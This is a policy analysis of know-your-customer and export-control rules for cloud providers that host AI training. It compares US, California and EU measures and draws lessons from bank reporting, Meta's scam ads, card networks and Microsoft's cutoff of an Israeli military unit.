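The United States first moved to make cloud providers identify their customers because foreign hackers were renting servers in the country under false names and abandoning them before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identities of their foreign customers.

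President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this to AI. It told Commerce to obtain three kinds of report:

- Developers would report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences.
- Owners of very large computing clusters, including cloud providers, would report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.
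- American IaaS providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The legal basis for requiring reports from developers and cluster owners was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Its maximum fine for wilful violations is $10,000, though offenders can also go to prison for a year.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required IaaS providers to collect every foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and send Commerce a yearly certification of their procedures. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule set no minimum purchase, so it would have covered someone renting a single server for $10 a month. A provider could earn an exemption from the identity checks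 by running an approved programme against abuse. Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries.

The same proposal gave providers 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with malicious cyber activity. The maximum civil penalty was the larger of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation could lead to 20 years in prison.

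Commerce still had to specify which models counted. Until it did, the executive order covered only training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second. A provider that rented 30,000 H100s to a developer for 100 days would have had nothing to report. The run would have met the first condition, but the cluster's peak would have been only 3 × 10^19 operations a second.

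Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for reporting training runs but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still revive the identity checks.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to American customers too. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

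### Export controls and rented chips

Other rules grew out of export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China since 2022. For a long time the controls did not apply to renting access to the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

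According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre without one.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the gap indirectly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The threshold for weights was again 10^26 operations. A provider that hosted such a training run for a foreign-owned customer was to treat the customer's ownership as a warning sign that the weights would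 later go abroad. If the provider went ahead without resolving the doubt, it risked penalties for assisting an illegal export.

Companies never had to act on these warnings. Most of the rule's duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

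In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on selling chips to China but required customer checks for the sales. BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences and would now consider each application on its merits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) reports that the change covers chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000 and a B200 about 36,000, so the new policy does not cover the B200.

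The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), accounts for the possibility that a buyer in China may rent the chips to others. The text filed with the Federal Register requires the company receiving the chips to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Applicants must also list remote users from countries of concern. The duty to screen thus falls on the foreign cloud provider, but BIS enforces it mainly through the American seller, which can't ship without a licence.

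### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, deals directly with renting. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Because the requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, it can apply to a data centre in Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, but incorrectly describes the rule as covering data centres in those countries.

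"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a provider must add up the computing it supplies from "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to work as one. The limit equals about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than frontier model developers, including some who wouldn't need to negotiate with a provider. For example, AWS lets a customer reserve 512 B200s through its short-term scheme, which is about 18 million TPP.

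It is less clear whose computing counts toward the limit. BIS's summary refers to supplying "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". If the limit applies to all such customers together, a data centre would need a licence after renting 40 H100s to each of 20 small Chinese firms.

A data centre that starts serving such customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions". Johnson reports that the 90 days apply to pending chip sales, but chips already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period. The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

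A company breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under export law, this includes being aware of a high probability of that use or deliberately avoiding finding out. BIS also says that data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly, including their indirect ownership. The chip seller therefore has to check the data centre, and the data centre has to check its renters. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned customers they could face lawsuits if they serve Chinese clients.

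The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos on a social network. It also extends licensing to all sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters don't need these licences if the seller reports the sale, so a local neocloud in Malaysia needs a licence for chips that an American hyperscaler there can import without one.

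The rule seems to leave one large gap. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so a data centre in Texas could apparently still rent it to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act, which is not yet law, would let BIS close this gap by extending its powers to foreigners' use of controlled chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill sets no computing threshold for providers to watch, because it leaves the rules to BIS. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, notes a companion bill in the Senate and expects providers to need stricter customer verification.

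### The European approach

The EU AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop AI models, which it calls "providers". A cloud provider counts as one only if it offers models of its own. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would cost about $36 million at the AWS price of $5.19 an hour for an H100.

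The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026, 3% would be close to $1 billion.

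This puts the duty on the company that knows what data it used, how the model performed in tests, and who will buy it. But if the developer in the hospital example never notified the Commission, the neocloud that hosted the training run would have no duty under the Act to report it, so the Commission would lack the independent source of information that Heim and colleagues wanted. The Commission would also struggle to reach a developer that trained its model abroad and never offered it in the EU.

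### Customers, computing and harm

Some rules depend on who the customer is, some on how much compute it uses, and some on what harm may follow. A provider cannot reliably judge that harm.

| Measure | Who the customer is | How much it computes | What harm may follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: identity checks | Any foreign customer | No minimum | Not considered | Proposed only |
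| 2024 proposal: training reports | Foreign customers | 10^26 operations, on a very large cluster | Help with malicious cyber activity | Lost its legal basis in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Any customer | Enough to train a covered model | Not judged by the operator | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Rule's warning signs | Foreign-owned customers | 10^26 operations | Export of the weights | Never enforced, now rescinded |
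| January 2026 export rule | Barred remote users | Not measured | Not judged by the data centre | In force |
| November 2026 rule | Companies based in listed countries | 12 million TPP | Recommender systems exempt | In force |
| EU AI Act | Any developer that sells in the EU | 10^25 operations | The developer assesses it | In force |

The American rules in force depend mainly on the customer's identity. Under the November rule, the amount of computing matters only for customers from the listed countries. A company from California or France could rent 30,000 chips abroad and train a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems without triggering the rule. Nationality may be a reasonable guide to which models will help a foreign army, the concern of export controls, but it is a poor guide to which developers will sell to criminal gangs.

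The November rule's exemption for recommender systems makes the purpose of training matter again. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 H100s in Norway and tells the data centre that it is training a recommender. Recommenders need training too, so power and chip readings wouldn't be enough to verify the claim. The data centre may have to take the company's word for it, and the company has an obvious reason to give the answer that qualifies for the exemption.

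### How the duties change the provider's calculation

A fine, like a court award, makes a harmful customer more expensive. Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty under the export rules at $374,474 per violation. That is less than 1% of the $50 million profit on the hypothetical $250 million contract, so a single fine would hardly matter even if it were certain. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. If regulators counted the rent as that value, the maximum would be $500 million, and the contract would stop being worthwhile if the chance of paying the maximum was above 10%. If the developer also brought in $50 million through the provider's catalogue, the chance would have to be above 20%, so this cross-side effect weakens a fine just as it weakens liability.

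Losing access to chips is probably the bigger threat. A neocloud that expects to earn $1 billion from chips it has yet to buy would refuse a $50 million profit if it saw more than a 5% chance of being cut off. Unlike liability, this penalty works well even on a company that couldn't pay a large fine. It works less well on a company that already has all the chips it needs.

Under a licensing rule, BIS makes the final decision, but the provider still decides whether to apply, which again depends on the customer's total margin. If an application costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of success, applying for a customer with a total margin of $50 million gains the provider $14 million on average. Providers will therefore apply on behalf of profitable customers and describe them as favourably as they can. BIS, unlike any provider, can compare those descriptions with what intelligence agencies know.

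Fines and licences don't help if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. A Chinese group could rent chips through a Singaporean company with Singaporean directors. Finding the ultimate parent takes effort, and a provider that succeeds loses a customer. If only actual knowledge counted, providers would do best not to ask. The broad definition of knowledge is therefore very important, though officials still have to prove that the provider ignored the signs.

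Whether a refused customer can go elsewhere depends on whom the duty covers. The 2024 proposal covered American providers and their resellers, so a foreign customer who didn't want to answer the questions could have rented the same chips from a French company. The November rule is tied to the chips instead, so it also binds a French company that uses Nvidia's. A refused customer can still, for example, use Chinese chips, rent from data centres in the United States or stay below the threshold. Staying below it would be difficult for a large run. To assemble 30,000 H100s in lots of 750, a customer would need 40 separate providers whose data centres weren't linked, and training a single model that way would be very slow. Splitting a job that needs 2,000 chips would be much easier.

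The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. This suggests that before the November rule, export controls on chips pushed customers toward the cloud rather than away from it.

### Crying wolf

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades, and their experience suggests that harsher penalties can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that monitors its customers' transactions and reports those that look like money laundering. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank if a transaction it didn't report turns out to be laundering. The bank is never certain whether a transaction is laundering, and its reports don't reliably convey how suspicious each transaction was.

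An example with made-up numbers shows what happens. A bank sees 10,000 unusual payments. There is a 50% chance of laundering for 100 of them, a 5% chance for another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance for the remaining 8,900. Filing a report costs the bank $500, and unreported laundering always comes to light later. The bank reports a payment if

chance of laundering × fine > cost of a report

The government can investigate only 100 payments. It picks them at random from the reported payments, or from all payments if there are no reports.

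| Fine | Reports | Share of reports that are right | Laundering found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 |
| $5,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $50,000 | 1,100 | 9% | 9 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |

A moderate fine leads the bank to report only the worst cases. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports everything, so the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. The bank also has no reason to examine payments carefully, because it will report them anyway.

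Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $4,500 would raise the bank's cost per report to $5,000. With a fine of $50,000, the bank would then report only payments with more than a 10% chance of being laundering, and the government would again find 50 cases.

The history of bank reporting fits this fairly well. Banks sent about 163,000 reports to FinCEN, the US agency that collects them, in 2000 and about 567,000 in 2006, as penalties grew much heavier. Takáts notes that prosecutions for money laundering fell as reports increased. In 2005 FinCEN's director, William Fox, complained of "defensive filing" by banks that wanted to protect themselves. A survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found in 2018 that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of reports.

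None of this proves that the fines made the reports less useful, because the law also changed after the September 2001 attacks to make more kinds of business and behaviour reportable. A report without a follow-up may still help an investigator who searches the database years later, and banks would like to file fewer reports. But the model's incentive is simple, and banks clearly respond to it.

This mostly doesn't carry over to training runs if reports are based only on size. The provider doesn't have to judge whether the customer seems suspicious, only whether the run passes 10^26 operations. There would also be few reports. If 60 runs a year passed the threshold and each took an analyst two weeks to review, three analysts could review them all, so the government wouldn't need the provider to pick out the worst ones.

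A fixed threshold would slowly lead to too many reports again. The chips that OpenAI was not using to serve users at the end of 2025 could complete about 108 training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. In practice OpenAI would train fewer and larger models, but more developers will reach 10^26 as computing gets cheaper. Raising the threshold as frontier runs grow would keep the number of reports manageable.

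Reports based on harm are much closer to what banks do. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to say whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, which any model that writes good software could. A provider facing a fine of twice the contract's value would sensibly report every large run by a foreign customer, and the government would learn nothing from its opinion of the model. The government would still learn who was training and how much computing they used, so the loss would be limited if officials had time to check every case. But if a proper check took a team several months and officials could manage only five of 60, they would need the provider's honest opinion about which five to check.

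The number of reports also matters less when the provider and the regulator can talk. A provider with 20 large customers, unlike a bank with millions of accounts, could call the regulator and say which one it is most worried about. But admitting that it wasn't worried about the other 19 would create evidence against the provider, so the regulator would have to promise not to punish honest mistakes.

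The November rule seems more likely to lead to too many refusals than too many applications. A licence application takes time, and the provider earns nothing from that customer while it waits. This delay works like the fee that Takáts recommends. A provider can avoid the delay by turning away any company whose ownership is hard to trace, and when chips are scarce another customer will take them immediately. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of charities and money transfer companies that seemed more trouble than they were worth.

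### What the industry says

Cloud companies and their trade associations could object when Commerce asked for comments in 2021, and again after the 2024 proposal. One common complaint was that identity checks wouldn't catch serious criminals, who can buy stolen identities and credit cards. This objection is strong for a customer renting one server but weak for a training run, because nobody rents 30,000 chips with a stolen credit card. Hidden ownership is the more serious risk at that scale, and the customer details listed in the proposal, such as a telephone number and an IP address, would do little to uncover it.

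Companies also complained about cost, especially for small providers, about delays to a service that customers expect to start within minutes, and about conflicts with foreign privacy laws. A minimum purchase threshold would address most of these concerns, since providers already negotiate with any customer who could train a frontier model. The lack of one was arguably the proposal's worst feature, at least as a rule about AI.

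Companies objected that they can't see what their customers are doing when they train AI models. This is largely right about a model's purpose and abilities, but less convincing about the size of a training run. A rule that punishes providers for wrong guesses about purpose or abilities would mainly produce the defensive reports that Takáts predicts.

Another objection is that American rules send business to foreign competitors. Oracle's Ken Glueck wrote in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%. That figure depended on how many licences BIS would have granted, and nobody can check it because the rule never operated. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues more mildly that bills such as the Remote Access Security Act would probably both hinder adversaries and limit innovation in the United States. Rules that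 apply wherever American chips are used partly answer the objection, because foreign providers that use those chips have to obey them too. But such rules also give those providers a reason to buy other chips when good ones become available.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the November rule as closing a way around existing controls and bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster object to another part of the rule, calling BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "significant but contestable". If BIS treats past rentals as violations, a provider that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could be punished for something it had been told was allowed. It would then have good reason to be wary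 of volunteering information about its current customers.

Some companies have opposed customer checks, but Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) proposed requiring companies that run powerful AI to know their customers. Microsoft may simply have thought this was right, but a duty on every provider would also cost a hyperscaler less per customer than it would cost smaller rivals.

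## How platforms have policed their customers in practice

There is hardly any public evidence on how platforms police AI training. The closest cases are data centres that rented chips to Chinese AI developers, and Microsoft's decision to cut off part of a foreign military. Advertising platforms, payment card networks and web-hosting companies have policed their customers for longer, but those customers are mostly smaller and harder to identify than a company that trains large models.

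### Renting chips to Chinese developers

Until November 2026, a data centre outside China could lawfully rent advanced Nvidia chips to most Chinese companies. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several of these deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to use the chips through Aolani Cloud. At the B200's speed and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 36 days on ByteDance's chips, 86 days on Tencent's, and a year and a half on INF Tech's.

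These customers were very valuable to their providers. Aolani was running about $100 million of hardware when w.media reported the ByteDance plan, and the new chips were worth 25 times as much. A provider that grows that fast for one customer has a strong financial reason not to refuse it. Tan adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

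The providers knew who these customers were, but they may have known less about what they were running. Chinese companies also use data centres in South-East Asia to serve customers abroad (The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025), so a large cluster isn't necessarily used for training. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, though they have the technical means to.

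Whether the rentals harmed anyone is disputed. American officials worry that they help China's army and intelligence services, but nobody has identified a victim. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a cluster in Thailand to get around export controls. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from its own work and from open cooperation. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* notes that such rentals were mostly legal, unless the customer was on a US sanctions list or hid its identity. The case therefore shows that providers kept serving customers the US government openly disapproved of, as long as this cost them nothing, but it can't show that they knowingly served dangerous ones.

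The US government then began to threaten their supply of chips. In August, BIS was already examining offshore rentals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Early in November, Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff passed on this condition by word of mouth, and it applied only to new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business."

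Nvidia acted about two weeks before BIS published its rule on remote access, but the review was already under way, so its restraint may not have been voluntary. Nvidia also had plenty of other buyers, so it risked little by being strict. Some sellers of Nvidia chips have since gone further than the rule, which allows small rentals without a licence. They now refuse to supply any neocloud that will rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Such excessive refusal is to be expected when a seller faces a large penalty for a mistake and can easily find another buyer.

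The US government had used the same threat before. The Decoder reports that in 2024 the government made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to Nvidia chips.

Refusing Chinese customers has probably cost the data centres less than they feared. Stan reports that rental prices for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, fell by about 7% in a month as Asian data centres looked for American customers. A provider that lost a $150 million contract would give up about $10 million if it rented the same chips to someone else for 7% less, but far more if it had built for one customer and couldn't find another.

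Displacement also followed the expected pattern. Before the rule, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing 8,000 or more chips, mainly to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The rule applies to American chips in Europe too. The week BIS announced it, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

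Providers and their suppliers changed their behaviour quickly once their chips were at risk, which is encouraging for AI training in general. But they were applying an easy test, since a provider can usually find out whether a well-known developer has its headquarters in Beijing. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a developer will sell to criminals.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

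Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military fit the theory less well. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI services to harm people in the Gaza war. It had reviewed the matter itself and hired an outside firm, and the reviews included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

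On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. Nine days later the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In September Microsoft's president told employees that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

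Microsoft's investigators reviewed the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. They learned how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. These findings supported parts of the *Guardian* report. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy promises prevented it from seeing.

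A provider investigating a training run would likewise depend on someone else to explain what the computing was for. The level of detail in the allegations also mattered. The first review followed general concerns and found nothing, while Microsoft justified the second by saying that the new allegations were "additional and precise".

The people under surveillance were outsiders, the customer was paying its bills, and no court or regulator had ordered Microsoft to act. A provider that cared only about revenue from this customer would have done nothing. Microsoft was probably protecting its reputation, but perhaps not mainly with investors and customers. It addressed its statements partly to its own staff, whom Hua and Spier's model leaves out. A company that competes for engineers can be harmed when they object to a customer, even if no other customer leaves.

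The decision probably cost Microsoft little. It hasn't said how much the unit paid, but it ended only some services and kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. The surveillance may have continued elsewhere. According to an excerpt from the *Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. If the move went ahead, Microsoft's refusal protected its reputation much more than it protected the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

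An AI developer's employees could also tip off journalists, but they would have to do it within a few months, before the training run finished, and about a model that hadn't harmed anyone yet. Microsoft could still interrupt the surveillance when the story came out, because stored recordings are useful to a military only while it can access them.

### No public refusal of a dangerous training run

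As far as the public record shows, no cloud provider has refused a customer, or reported one to a government, because of the harm a model in training might do. Moonshot's Indonesian deal comes closest, but the customer withdrew, and the issue was the customer's nationality.

This silence is weak evidence. Providers keep negotiations confidential, the customers they refuse have no reason to publicize it, and a provider could warn the authorities privately. The American rules that would have required reports on training runs also never took effect. Still, if providers were regularly examining large training runs for danger, at least some would probably mention it when describing their safety policies.

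### Scam advertising on Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is fully a two-sided platform. Advertisers pay to reach users, who mostly pay nothing. Fraudulent advertisements harm those users, so under the theory Meta has more reason to screen its customers than a company that rents out chips does. In late 2025 the news agency Reuters published internal documents showing how Meta weighed this harm against its income. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles.

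In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Its software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, and Meta banned only those rated at least 95% likely to be one. That threshold makes sense for a company that considers losing one honest advertiser as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones. Meta was also more lenient with large customers. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. Big spenders also run more advertisements, so these figures may exaggerate the difference in leniency.

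In the first half of 2025, Meta's managers told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. This limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. If scams and banned goods still made up 10.1% of Meta's revenue, the team could remove only about 1.5% of the revenue from them.

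Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he didn't give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025. Stone argued that Meta fights scams because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them, which would also be the theory's explanation.

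That reason seems to have affected which scams Meta tackled first. In 2022 it told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and well-known brands, because these scams might upset public figures and other advertisers. It classed scam advertising in general as a low-severity problem. Users are evidently too unlikely to leave, or too unaware of the risk, for Meta to treat their losses as its own.

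Meta also charged suspected fraudsters more instead of banning them. Suspects below the 95% threshold had to pay extra to win auctions for advertising space. In the theory, a higher price for harmful customers gives the platform more reason to keep them. Reuters found some support for this, since the higher prices offset part of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam advertisements. But Stone said tests had shown a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in total revenue. If so, Meta accepted a small loss to reduce the harm.

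Verifying the identity of every advertiser would have cost much more. The documents give several amounts that Meta could compare:

| Item | Meta's estimate |
|---|---|
| Income from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk | $7 billion a year |
| Fines it expected for scam advertisements | Up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying all advertisers | About $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8% of the total, or $7.9 billion a year |
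| Cost if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

The expected fines were too small to change Meta's behaviour. Its staff wrote in November 2024 that the income from legally risky advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. They also recorded that the leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy. Liability in Europe and Britain would have been a more serious threat, since it could have cost nearly as much as verifying every advertiser in the world.

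Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Meta found in tests that verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but it had also begun scanning advertisements itself and had set up a website for complaints.

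Much of the harm then moved to other countries, because Meta's software showed unverified advertisers' advertisements more often there when they couldn't reach people in Taiwan. Staff wrote that both the revenue and the harm had shifted. When a platform turns customers away, a rival usually gains the business, but here Meta kept most of it. A hyperscaler with data centres in many countries could likewise move a training run to another country if only one country required it to refuse the customer.

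Meta's enforcement in China shows that concern for revenue can keep a platform from acting on evidence of abuse, even when it knows how to reduce that abuse. In 2024 the company found that about 19% of its advertising income from China, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% within six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the big advertising agencies behind many of the violations, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

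Google is a counterexample. It sells the same kind of advertising and has a similar incentive not to turn away paying customers, yet in 2020 it announced that it would gradually verify all its advertisers. By 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's own staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google may have expected regulation sooner or had less to lose, which would fit the theory, but the theory wouldn't have predicted which company would act first. Companies with similar incentives still have some freedom to choose how strictly they police their customers.

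Identity checks are a much smaller burden for large cloud customers. Meta balked at a cost of at least $20 per advertiser, which is negligible next to a $250 million contract. Leniency toward big customers is more likely to carry over to the cloud. OpenAI accounts for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, roughly the share of its own revenue that Meta attributed to scams and banned goods. The comparison does not imply misconduct by OpenAI, but it suggests that a manager at a hyperscaler who wanted to suspend such a customer would face the same objection as Meta's staff, with all of the revenue depending on a single decision.

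### Payment card networks

Card networks face both fraud that costs their members money and sales that harm other people, and they have treated the two very differently.

When a thief uses a stolen credit card in the United States, federal law limits the cardholder's loss to $50, so banks and shops bear nearly all the cost. To limit this fraud, Visa and Mastercard track shops whose customers dispute unusually many payments, and they can fine the banks that serve those shops. In October 2015 they also began holding a bank or shop responsible for losses from counterfeit cards if it had failed to adopt chip cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops that had switched to chips was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Some fraudsters moved to online shopping, where the chip offers no protection.

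The networks took longer to act against videos of sexual abuse on the website Pornhub. The victims were outsiders, and the videos didn't cause disputed payments. In December 2020 the *New York Times* published a column by Nicholas Kristof about victims whose abuse had appeared on the site. Within a week, both networks had blocked their cards on the site. Pornhub deleted most of its videos a few days later. Mastercard later required banks to check that adult websites verified the age and identity of everyone shown.

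The risk of liability also changed the card networks' behaviour. In July 2022 a federal judge in California allowed one victim to pursue a claim against Visa for its part in the business. Within days, Visa and Mastercard suspended payments for advertising on Pornhub, which they had still been processing. The ruling was preliminary, and no court had awarded damages.

Card networks can be very effective when they do act, because few alternatives exist. Levchenko and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and software advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. They found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the products. The sellers could replace a website in hours, but finding a new bank was harder. A developer that needs 30,000 chips also depends on a supplier that is hard to replace, although it has more cloud providers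 to try than a shop has card networks.

Governments have used this power informally. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for prostitution. Both did so almost at once. A federal appeals court then ruled that Dart had violated the First Amendment by threatening the companies in order to suppress speech. An American official who quietly pressed a cloud provider to drop an AI developer might face a similar challenge, particularly if the official objected to what the developer's model would output.

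Pornhub and Backpage were large, named businesses, as AI developers are, so the card networks could identify them without sophisticated tests. The networks did need a reason to act, and journalists and campaigners could point to harm that had already happened. But a cloud provider that waited for the same kind of evidence would act only after the model had been trained.

### Abuse at web-hosting companies

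Web-hosting companies rent out space on their computers, which makes them the closest of these businesses to cloud providers. Criminals use them to run fake bank websites, spread malicious software and control networks of hacked machines. Most of the victims have no relationship with the hosting company. Researchers have measured this abuse for years and have run experiments, which nobody has done for AI training.

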